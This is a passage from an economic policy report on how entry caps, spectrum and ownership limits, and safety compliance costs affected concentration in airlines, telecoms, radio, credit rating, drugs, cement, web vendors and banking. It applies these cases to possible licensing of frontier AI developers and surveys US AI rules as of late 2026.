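Some of the record fits Stigler's theory less well. The trunks were not especially profitable, because airlines that could not compete on price added flights instead, and half-empty planes used up much of the margin. Congress had also told the board to promote the industry, so the board was partly following instructions when it protected the airlines. The board also began to dismantle its own controls. In 1975 its chairman, John Robson, proposed an experiment in which new and existing airlines could start and stop services freely, and his successor, Alfred Kahn, opened many routes before Congress acted. However, most of the trunks lobbied against deregulation, which is better evidence for Stigler because it suggests that they valued the protection even though it had not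 made them rich.

President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. In *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*, Keller (2018) calls the result a "seismic change" for American airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power over routes at the end of 1981 and closed three years later. Midway, New York Air, People Express and America West began flying within about five years of the act, and Southwest and Pacific Southwest moved into interstate routes. Starting an airline was fairly cheap because newcomers could lease used aircraft and hire experienced crews.

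Most of the newcomers did not last. People Express began in 1981, became one of the country's largest airlines, ran short of money and sold itself to a rival, Texas Air, in a deal agreed in 1986. The established carriers had learned to route passengers through hubs, where a newcomer with a few planes could not match their connections. They rewarded loyal passengers with free flights and matched low fares on routes where they faced a challenger. The government also approved nearly every merger of the mid-1980s. After another round of mergers between 2008 and 2013, American, Delta, United and Southwest carried about four fifths of domestic traffic, including their regional partners' flights. Three of these four were among the 16 trunks of 1938, and Southwest had started where the board had no authority.

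Travellers still gained from deregulation, since average fares fell a good deal when adjusted for inflation, but the large number of independent airlines did not last.

### Cellular telephones: two licences, then a limit on spectrum

The airline rule closed an existing industry, whereas the limit on cellular telephone carriers was set before the industry began. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that in 1981 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, authorised only two carriers in each area to build cellular systems. One licence in each area went to the local telephone company and the other to an outside applicant. The outside licences attracted so many applicants that the FCC stopped comparing them and held lotteries instead. Two equal carriers give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 5,000, the lowest possible with two firms, so growth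 in demand could not lower it while the rule stood.

By 1995, when one American in ten used cellular service, the FCC had come to think that two carriers were too few, and it called the duopoly "less than fully competitive". It had set aside 143 megahertz of spectrum (a measure of the width of a band of frequencies) for a competing service, almost three times what the cellular carriers had. It auctioned the new licences instead of choosing the recipients itself, and issued the first in June 1995.

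Existing carriers might simply have bought up the new licences. To prevent this, the FCC adopted a cap in 1994. Under the rule, as the FCC described it in 1999, no company could hold more than 45 megahertz of the main mobile spectrum in one area. The cap covered about 180 megahertz in all, so if companies used all of it there had to be at least four:

180 / 45 = 4

The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* describes the cap's aim as avoiding "excessive concentration of licenses" while keeping incentives for innovation and efficiency. Unlike the earlier duopoly rule, which set a maximum number of carriers, the cap set a minimum without choosing the companies.

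The two original carriers in each area kept most of the customers for years. In 1999 the FCC decided to keep the cap after seeing data that cellular carriers still had more than 80 percent of the national wireless market, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Keeps Spectrum Cap for Urban Markets*. The data came from a trade group that wanted the cap to stay, but two commissioners said they found it convincing. The newcomers, who had received their first licences four years earlier, were slow to gain customers partly because they had to build networks across the country while the incumbents' were already running.

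*FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reported that in November 2001 the FCC voted 3–1 to raise its spectrum limit to 55 megahertz at once and abolish it in January 2003. Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream, which were all at the limit in several markets, welcomed the decision. Under a 55-megahertz limit, three carriers could hold 165 of the 180 megahertz, leaving a fourth with 15, too little to compete seriously. The FCC also let companies own stakes in both original cellular carriers in urban areas, reasoning that those carriers no longer had a significant first-mover advantage there. It kept the ban in most rural areas, where the original carriers still dominated. It later dropped the rural ban too, by a 3–2 vote, and RCR Wireless reported that it would judge such mergers case by case.

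Six carriers had national networks when the spectrum cap ended. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, which left four. The Cingular deal would have exceeded the old cap in many cities. T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, and since then there have been three. If carriers had equal shares, going from six to three would have doubled the concentration index. Regulators tried to replace Sprint by helping the satellite company Dish build a fourth network, but in 2025 Dish's parent agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX.

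Besides the end of the cap, high fixed costs were probably also a cause, because every new generation of mobile technology required a new national network. Verizon and AT&T, the two carriers with the closest ties to the original cellular licences, are still among the three. T-Mobile's American business grew out of the licences that the FCC auctioned in the 1990s, so the decision to add competitors had a lasting effect, though a smaller one than the FCC had hoped for.

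### Radio: a limit on how much one company could own

The FCC also limited the number of radio stations a single company could own nationwide. The limit was seven AM and seven FM stations in the 1950s and twenty of each by 1994. It did not directly fix the number of owners. With forty stations each, about 260 companies could have owned every commercial station in the country, but there were about 6,600 owners in 1995, according to Macmillan's *Radio Ownership*, with an average of fewer than two stations each. The limit affected only a handful of large chains.

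Its removal nevertheless changed the industry within a few years. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished the national limit and let one company own up to eight stations in the largest local markets. That year 2,100 stations were sold for a total of $15 billion. At a U.S. Senate hearing on radio ownership, a senator said Clear Channel Communications had grown from 60 stations in 1996 to more than 1,200. It had 453 by October 1998, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *FCC Dawdled as Radio Grew*. It grew mostly by buying other chains. Two of the largest were Jacor in 1998 and AMFM in 1999, according to Macmillan's *The Economics of Broadcast Radio*.

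By 2005 the number of owners had fallen by a third, to about 4,400. George Williams, an FCC economist, measured a 39 percent decline over the eleven years to 2007, as Radio World reported, and most of it came in the first few years. The number of commercial stations, however, grew by 754 after the act, from 10,257 to 11,011, according to *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation* (2017).

A national index can also be misleading for radio. DiCola (2006) calculated in *False Premises, False Promises* that the four largest companies had 48 percent of listeners in 2005 and the ten largest had almost two thirds. If the four had 12 percent each, they would add only 4 × 12² = 576 points to the index, far below the level of even a moderately concentrated market. But a listener in one city cannot tune in to a station in another, and one company could own eight stations in a single city. In 104 local markets,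 some companies owned more stations than the limit allowed, because the FCC drew each market's boundaries from the reach of the stations' signals. FCC staff had called this method "illogical" in a review of the ownership rules.

DiCola wrote for the Future of Music Coalition, a musicians' group that opposed consolidation. The evidence of harm is mixed. Advertising rates nearly doubled in the eleven years after the act, which is consistent with stations gaining market power, but the economy was also growing. Radio listening fell 22 percent from its 1989 peak, but the decline began before the act. Despite its size, Clear Channel sold many stations during and after the 2007–2009 recession, renamed itself iHeartMedia and filed for bankruptcy in 2018 under heavy debts, though it remained the largest owner.

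### Credit rating: an official status for three companies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Nobody needs permission to publish such opinions, and about 150 agencies existed before the 2008 financial crisis. In 1975, however, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, gave some agencies' ratings legal weight. Brokers had to hold capital in case their investments lost value, and a new SEC rule let them hold less against bonds with good ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. An SEC letter in March 1976 made clear that this meant Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of the rule.

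Use of the status spread well beyond brokers to other federal and state regulators, foreign governments and private contracts, so a borrower with a rating from an unrecognised agency got much less for the fee. The SEC never defined what an agency had to do to qualify, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up its approach as "we know it when we see it." According to the SEC's *Rating Agencies and the Use of Credit Ratings* (2003), the most important criterion was that the main users of ratings already widely accepted the agency's. This was difficult for new agencies to meet because it was hard to gain wide use without the status.

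The SEC recognised four more credit rating agencies between 1975 and 2000, but all four merged with or were bought by other recognised agencies, which left the original three. By 2005 the SEC had recognised two more, bringing the total to five, according to its *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005).

Scholars disagree about whether the rule caused the concentration. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that it turned the industry into a cartel protected by a government barrier, while the economic historian Richard Sylla regards it as a minor detail. A 1974 report on municipal bonds supports Sylla in part. Around 1970, before the SEC had recognised any agency, Moody's rated 95 percent of bonds by value and S&P rated 65 percent. The 1975 rule therefore did not create their lead, though it may well have preserved it. An earlier rule, from 1936, may have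 helped them by steering banks towards bonds with good ratings in "recognized rating manuals".

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 required the SEC to publish its criteria and register agencies that met them. The number of recognised agencies rose from five in 2005 to ten, where it still stood at the end of 2024. In 2007 the big three had issued 98.8 percent of all outstanding ratings. At the end of 2023 their share was still 94.15 percent, according to a staff report from the SEC (2025).

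The total understates the competition. Government bonds account for more than three quarters of all ratings, and the newer agencies have hardly entered that field. They do better in other categories, according to SEC figures for the end of 2023.

| Type of debt | Share of S&P, Moody's and Fitch | Largest other agency |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 98.9% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Financial institutions | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
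| Corporate | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% | A.M. Best, 33.4% |
| All ratings | 94.2% | DBRS, 3.0% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from the individual shares, is about 3,670 for all ratings, equivalent to 2.7 equal firms. Without government bonds it is about 2,300, or 4.3 equal firms. A.M. Best specialises in insurance. DBRS and KBRA gained ground in newer kinds of asset-backed securities (bonds that pay out of a pool of loans), where investors had no long history with any agency. In 2023 DBRS rated 88 percent of new securities backed by student loans, but the big three still took 91.9 percent of revenue across the industry that year.

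The remaining barriers are mostly private. The investment guidelines of pension funds and other investors often require bonds to have ratings from particular agencies, and many name the big three. Some bond indices do the same, and funds that track an index buy only the bonds in it. Congress could change the SEC's criteria, but not thousands of investment guidelines. The SEC can also still keep agencies out. In March 2026 it doubted whether Egan-Jones had the resources to rate government debt and asset-backed securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). After the SEC's decision in August, Egan-Jones published an outline of its "path to registration", which suggests that the SEC had turned it down.

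### Limits on number and limits on size

The Civil Aeronautics Board and the cellular duopoly held the number of firms down. The spectrum cap and the radio limit restricted firms' size, which kept the number up. The SEC's recognised status worked much like a limit on entry for 30 years, although it set no number.

A government that wants more firms can remove a limit on entry, but new firms take longer to appear than mergers take to happen after a limit on size is removed. Radio chains bought 2,100 stations in the year the limit on their size was removed. A new mobile carrier needed years to build a network, and a new rating agency may need decades to win the confidence of pension funds.

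A limit on entry can also keep the number of firms low after it is repealed. Suppose that in the free-entry model's example with room for four firms (S = 100 and F = 3), a regulator admits only two for twenty years. In that time the two firms win customers' trust, so a newcomer has to spend an extra amount E each year to be taken seriously. When the regulator opens the market, a third firm would earn 3.25 after its ordinary fixed cost but before E. If E is more than 3.25, the third firm stays out, and the market keeps two firms although four could have survived if entry had been open from the start.

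The firms that led under the old rules have been hard to displace. The three agencies that the SEC named in 1976 are still the three largest, three of the four big airlines were trunk carriers in 1938, and two of the three national mobile carriers grew out of the cellular duopoly. The rules may explain only part of this, because regulators tend to protect firms that are already strong. Moody's, for example, led before 1975 and might have kept its lead without the rule. Newcomers did best where the incumbents' advantage was smallest, as DBRS and KBRA did in new kinds of securities.

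### What frontier AI has in common with these industries

A licensing rule for frontier AI could most easily repeat the airline case by requiring developers to show that they have handled dangerous models safely, which a regulator might reasonably want. Only companies that already build such models could show this, just as only existing airlines had a record of flying. The requirement would protect incumbents even if they never asked for protection. The strength of this effect would depend on details such as whether a newcomer could qualify by hiring experienced staff or by passing tests on smaller models.

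Entry after a repeal would be harder in AI than it was in airlines. People Express could lease its planes and return them if it failed, but a developer cannot recover the cost of a training run. On the other hand, frontier AI has nothing quite like an airline hub. Passengers need an airline that flies where they are going, but a business that reaches models through a service such as OpenRouter can switch developers without rebuilding its product.

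Spectrum has no close equivalent in AI. Only the government could release more of it, so the FCC had to set the number of carriers, at least indirectly, when it divided the frequencies. Companies make chips and sell them to whoever pays, and no agency has to allocate them. A government could copy the spectrum cap by limiting each developer's share of the most advanced computing power. A limit of one quarter would guarantee at least four holders. But most of the world's AI computing power is probably already outside the frontier laboratories, so that limit might not constrain any of them. A stricter one would slow the leaders without giving anyone else the knowledge to replace them.

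Radio is the closest match for how AI developers disappear. Inflection, Adept and Character.ai made deals with larger companies, much as small radio chains sold themselves to Clear Channel, and did not fail for lack of a licence. But a limit on size would cost more in AI. Splitting a radio company with 1,200 stations into two would duplicate only some programming and management, while two AI developers each have to pay to train their own model.

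The history of credit rating is the strongest lesson about reputation, but it applies only partly to frontier AI. Investors learn whether a rating was right when the borrower defaults or doesn't, often years later, so they rely on a long record. Within days of a new model's release, anyone can test how well it writes code, which helps explain how xAI rose so quickly. Safety is more like credit risk, because a rare and serious failure may not appear in any test. Cautious buyers may therefore prefer developers they already know. If governments, hospitals and insurers wrote a short list of approved developers into their own rules, the list could remain in thousands of contracts after the government had dropped it, as the names of the big three rating agencies did.

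Rivals in the four industries could not cheaply copy the leader's product from outside, but an AI developer can train a model on a leader's answers and publish it. A cap on frontier developers would therefore limit the number of organisations with strong models less than the airline rule limited the number of airlines. An American cap would also not apply to developers abroad. Southwest grew up in Texas because the Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority over flights within the state, and for its first years it could not sell tickets to other states. Moonshot and Z.ai are also outside the reach of an American licence, but they can already offer their models to American customers unless the government keeps them out.

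## How do safety approval and compliance costs change an industry?

Most safety rules do not cap the number of firms. Anyone may develop a drug, build a cement plant or open a bank if they can pay for the tests, satisfy the inspectors and wait for approval. These rules can still reduce the number of firms by raising costs, but this effect is harder to see than that of an airline board turning newcomers away. Economists have tried to measure it in the American drug, cement and banking industries, and for European data protection rules.

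### Costs that do not grow with sales

Some compliance costs rise with output, such as testing every batch of a product, but many are fixed. A company that must hire a safety officer, commission an audit and write an annual report spends about the same whether it has a thousand customers or ten million. If these requirements cost $30 million a year, that is 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 30 percent for one with $100 million. The smaller company can't simply raise its prices to cover the cost, because its customers can switch to the larger one, which needs to raise prices by only 0.3 percent.

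Approval delays hurt small firms by draining their cash. Suppose a regulator takes six months to review every new product. A young company with nothing else to sell spends $20 million a month on staff and equipment, so it needs $120 million to last through the review. If it has only $100 million, it runs out a month before the decision. An established company can cover the same expenses with sales of its older products. Waiting also costs a young company more because its investors demand a higher return. Income of $100 million received a year from now is worth about $95 million today to a company that raises money at 5 percent, but only $80 million to one that pays 25 percent.

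The free-entry model shows when a compliance cost is large enough to remove a firm. With n firms in the market, each earns S/(n + 1)² before fixed costs. If a rule adds a yearly cost K to the fixed cost F, the market holds the largest n for which

S/(n + 1)² ≥ F + K

In the running example, S is 100 and F is 3, in billions of dollars a year. Each of the four firms earns 4 before fixed costs and 1 after them, so the number of firms stays the same until K exceeds 1.

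| Rule | Firms | Each earns after all fixed costs | Customers' gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.0 | 32.0 |
| Compliance cost of 0.06 | 4 | 0.94 | 32.0 |
| Compliance cost of 1.2 | 3 | 2.05 | 28.1 |
| Cap of two firms | 2 | 8.1 | 22.2 |
| Cap of two and compliance cost of 1.2 | 2 | 6.9 | 22.2 |

A compliance cost of 0.06 reduces profits and changes nothing else. At a cost of 1.2, four firms would each lose 0.2, so one leaves, and the remaining three each earn twice what they did before the rule. A firm that expects to be one of the three therefore has good reason to support the rule. Customers lose 3.9 a year and the firms together gain about 2.2, so the rule is worth having if the added safety is worth more than the net loss of about 1.7. Under a cap of two firms, both stay in the market unless the compliance cost, K, exceeds 8.1, when only one can survive.

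A delay reduces S instead of raising F. If a product would normally sell for three years before something better replaces it, and a review takes up the first year, S falls from 100 to about 67 and the market has room for three firms.

Firms in the model are identical, so it can't predict which one will leave. In real industries, the smallest or newest firm usually leaves.

### New drugs after 1962

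From 1938, American law required a safety review of new drugs, but a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress tightened the law. Companies now had to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half.

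The law was not the only possible cause. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, set out five explanations for the decline and tried to separate them by comparing the United States with other countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American regulation accounts for a further halving. Britain also introduced some safety checks in the 1960s, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation in general.

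Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used the same British comparison to examine which American firms had suffered, measuring a firm's size by its research spending. Research productivity collapsed among smaller firms. The largest firms apparently gained, because reduced competition brought them extra sales that outweighed their own loss of productivity. The surviving firms in the model gain in the same way when K is 1.2.

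Large companies could spread the cost of trials over many drugs and move some research to countries with looser rules, which explains part of the difference. Reviewers' familiarity with a company may explain some of the rest. A reviewer who has seen ten applications from one company knows how far to trust its laboratories and can decide on the eleventh sooner. An impartial regulator can therefore be faster with older and larger firms, so a large-firm advantage in approvals is not by itself evidence of regulatory capture.

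Thomas measured who produced new drugs, not shares of sales, and the small firms' disadvantage in research did not last in its original form. Since the 1980s, small biotechnology companies have become a major source of new drugs. Many license their discoveries or sell themselves to large companies when they reach the expensive final trials. The approval process seems to have left invention fairly open to small firms while concentrating the final trials in large ones.

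The 1962 law gave Americans evidence about whether drugs work. It wasn't what protected them from thalidomide, which an FDA reviewer had already kept off the market under the 1938 rules. When the FDA reviewed products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it found about a thousand of some 3,400 ineffective. But the law also meant that some patients waited longer for a useful drug or never got one, and nobody has a comparable count of them.

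### Cement plants after 1990

Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers sell most of it within 200 miles of the plant, and the median American market has only four firms. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing plants to obtain operating permits. Anyone building a new plant also had to pass an environmental certification, which the industry expected to add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building one. The Environmental Protection Agency then took 12 years to issue final emission limits. So for the rest of the 1990s, the law made it harder to enter the industry without making cement much more expensive to produce.

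*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) used this gap to isolate the cost of entry. The study covers the country's regional markets from 1980 to 1999 and infers costs from what firms did. If a new plant in some market would have earned a good deal and nobody built one, the cost of entry was probably higher than those earnings. Ryan estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22 percent after 1990, from about $183 million to $223 million, while the other costs did not change significantly. Firms entered regional markets 15 times before the amendments and four times afterwards. Exits fell from 51 to six, as one would expect if staying had become more profitable.

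Ryan then simulated a typical market that starts with two firms and has room for two more. Four firms were active in 132 of 200 periods at the old entry cost but in only 78 at the new one. The average price rose from $66.82 to $68.36 a ton. Customers lost about $63 million per market in present value, while the largest established firm gained $33 million, far more than its permit cost. The national loss was at least $810 million.

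The usual way to estimate the cost of such a rule is to add up what firms spend on equipment and permits. That method would have shown established firms losing money. The free-entry model explains why they gained. Suppose three firms are already in the market and the rule adds a cost of 1.2 for newcomers only. A newcomer would earn 4 and pay 4.2, so it stays out, and the three firms each make a profit of 3.25 instead of the 1 they would make with a fourth firm in the market.

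Concentration kept rising for at least a decade. The four largest firms had 28 percent of the national market in 1992, 33.5 percent in 1997 and 38.7 percent in 2002. Part of this rise may continue an older trend, since their share had been 24 percent in 1977. National shares are also a poor measure of concentration in an industry that sells locally.

The evidence that the amendments caused the drop in entry is good but not conclusive. Production and prices both rose in the later 1990s, which would normally attract new plants, so something was probably keeping them out. But Ryan had no unregulated country or industry for comparison, and imports more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1998, which gave companies another way to meet demand. The estimated increase in the cost of entry is at least four times what the industry expected certification to cost, so it may include other obstacles that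 grew at the same time. The estimate also has a wide margin of error.

Ryan left the benefits of cleaner air out of the calculation because they were too hard to measure, but they were probably small in the period studied. The amendments reduced competition, but as far as Ryan knew, no cement company had changed its production process because of them even by 2009, partly because the industry was fighting them in court. Any early reduction in emissions would have come from firms making less cement.

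### Websites and apps after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, applies to firms anywhere that serve people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Large companies can more easily afford the lawyers needed to comply, and they can also benefit when their customers become cautious.

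Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied vendors whose code runs on other companies' websites to show advertisements, count visitors or host videos. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular sites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site used about 15 percent fewer vendors, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, had risen from 146 to 171 for vendors.

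Both figures look small because the index counts every link between a site and a vendor, and most sites use many vendors at once. Google's advertising platform reached 78 percent of the sites but had only 14.5 percent of the links to advertising vendors. The increase in the index is more informative than its level, and it came from Google and Facebook. Without them, the index would have fallen slightly. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google.

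Small vendors lost ground here mainly because customers left them, not because compliance costs bankrupted them. A website that shares data with a careless vendor takes on some of the legal risk, so it has a reason to stay with vendors it knows. Investors who insist on ratings from the big three credit rating agencies similarly favor established firms.

By the end of 2018 the overall concentration index was back at 146, but among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely, it was still 6.3 percent higher than before the law. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Even sites with audiences outside the EU cut their links to vendors.

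Weak enforcement may be why the effect faded. European regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites had little reason to stay cautious. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years, and that growth may have made up for the initial drop. Johnson and colleagues therefore trust their one-week results more than their later ones. They also had no clean comparison group, because the law reached so many sites. They can show that concentration rose when websites took the law seriously, but not what several years of strict enforcement would have done.

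GDPR had a larger effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the rate of new app releases fell by 47 percent.

The existing apps that the law removed from the store were probably ones that hardly anyone used, since their owners knew how little the apps earned. But developers can't tell in advance which new apps will succeed, and the number that reached 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues used a model of entry and demand to calculate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps.

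The 32 percent figure depends heavily on the model, and the data end 17 months after the law took effect, so they can't show whether entry later recovered. Janßen and colleagues counted apps and did not measure market shares. Apps launched under the law had more users each, as one would expect if only the more promising projects were still worth starting. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey missed any developer who had already left the business.

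The privacy gains were modest in these data. Apps became less intrusive, but they had already been moving that way before the law. Websites shared data with fewer vendors for a few months, and a larger proportion of that data went to Google and Facebook. People who worry about how much those two companies know might not consider that an improvement.

### New banks after 2008

Of the four industries, American banking had the steepest fall in entry, but there is the least evidence that regulation caused it. An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year between 1976 and 2009. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in total. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began holding new banks to their original business plans for seven years instead of three, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis. Many people in the industry blamed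 the rules.

In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), Adams and Gramlich of the Federal Reserve pointed out that interest rates had fallen almost to zero at the same time. A new bank has no old loans at higher rates and keeps much of its money in short-term reserves, so low rates hurt it more than they hurt established banks. They used data on American counties from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how interest rates, income, population and other conditions affected the number of new banks. They added a separate term for anything that changed nationally from 2010, and could then include or exclude each influence.

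| Economic conditions | Anything new since 2010 | Predicted new banks a year |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2006 | Excluded | 136 |
| As in 2013 | Excluded | 34 |
| As in 2006 | Included | 9 |

The weak economy alone would have cut the number of new banks by 75 percent, and the other changes since 2010 would have cut it by 94 percent in a healthy economy. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because the effects multiply. If a quarter of founders are still willing to start a bank in the weak economy, and 6 percent of those remain after the other changes, about two new banks open each year.

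The 94 percent covers everything that was new after 2010, including regulation, investors' fear of another crisis and any special damage from interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich concluded that regulation alone might explain anywhere from none of the fall to about 93 percent of it. They had some evidence against the higher figures. Existing banks also opened far fewer branches in new areas, which rules for new banks could not have caused, and operating costs apart from interest did not visibly rise after the crisis.

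Low interest rates do not seem to have been the main obstacle to new banks, since only nine opened in 2023, when rates rose above 5 percent. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026), which covers 1960 to 2023, found that technology had the largest influence. Online banking lets a large bank serve a distant town without a branch, which leaves less room for a new local bank. The paper estimates that substantially cutting both regulation and opening capital would add only five or six banks a year by one calculation and 13 by another. An average of 185 new banks a year opened between 1960 and 2006.

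Jones and colleagues had only 64 yearly observations, and they measured technology by national spending on computers and software, which has risen almost continuously. Anything else that built up over the same decades, including regulation, could produce a similar result. They measured regulation partly by the number of pages in the federal government's official journal, which covers the whole economy. The FDIC's change of policy is a more direct test. In 2016 the agency went back to three years for new banks, and few more opened in the following years.

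Few new banks have opened in more than 15 years, despite a small recovery in 2026. Reosti (2026), in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*, counted the seventh new bank of the year in September, the first in Louisiana since 2010. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, reported research suggesting that even a sharp cut in regulation would not bring bank openings back to their earlier pace.

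The rules addressed a real danger. About 13 percent of the banks founded between 2000 and 2008 failed, compared with about 5 percent of small established banks. Requiring more opening capital protects depositors and the insurance fund, and Jones and colleagues warn that relaxing the requirement would lead to more early failures. But the number of young banks that fail is a poor measure of whether a safety rule works, because few can fail if hardly any open.

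### Designs that spare newcomers

A government can reduce the burden on small firms without lowering the standard, for example by letting them share the cost of testing. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical goods for many manufacturers since the 1890s, so a small lamp maker pays for a test instead of its own laboratory. In the model, a compliance cost of 1.2 per firm removes the fourth firm. If the four firms instead share one facility that costs 1.2, each pays 0.3 and all four stay. Firms can share equipment and expertise, but not work that each product needs separately, such as a clinical trial of a drug.

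Fee waivers are simpler but usually smaller. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug that comes with clinical data, and a small company can have the fee waived on its first application. It still has to run the trials, which cost far more. Governments could also subsidise part of the cost of trials, but the form of the subsidy affects who benefits. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) examines carbon rules for cement that return part of the compliance cost through a subsidy on production. A payment per ton goes mostly to the largest producers, so a fixed rebate would help a newcomer more.

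A coverage threshold exempts firms below a certain size from a rule, but it also gives them a reason not to grow. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, firms just below that line are noticeably less likely to innovate than others. Thresholds suit rules about harms that grow with a firm's size, such as pollution, but they suit drug regulation badly because a small company's drug can be as dangerous as a large company's. This is presumably why the FDA waives the fee for small companies but still requires trials.

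Deadlines for the regulator help most where delay is the main burden. Under the 1938 drug law, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Such a rule protects applicants, but an overworked agency may let through a product that nobody has examined. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency commits to target dates, but a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses one.

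In August 2026 the FDIC adopted a deadline for deciding on new banks. It will give qualified applicants a contingent approval within 120 days and then a year to organise the bank, according to Sanneh (2026), *FDIC introduces contingent approval for de novo applicants*. Founders can presumably put off much of their hiring until they have that approval, so the wait should cost them less. But a new national bank also needs a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the FDIC's deadline does not shorten the queue there. The OCC had received 40 applications in 18 months, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026). By November it had a backlog and too few staff, and PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warned that later applicants might find approval harder to get.

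## Would licensing or release approval leave fewer frontier AI developers?

Licensing requires an organisation to have official permission to carry on an activity. With release approval, a developer may release a model only after an authority has accepted it as safe enough. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires licensing or release approval for frontier AI. Developers do have to document, test and report on their models, and Congress is considering bills that would add to these duties, including one that would require approval before release.

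### The rules in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order has agencies test in secret how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

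Some officials had at least talked as if they wanted more, comparing the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders.

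On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that the companies promised: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. If Congress later turns those standards into law, newcomers will have to follow rules that the largest companies wrote.

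The voluntary system may be stricter than it looks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration in effect already requires approval before release, and that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Newcomers would find such an informal veto hard to plan around because they would not know what standard their models had to meet.

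California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, whose main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue is exempt from the heavier duties, so a newcomer avoids them for roughly the years it spends trying to catch up.

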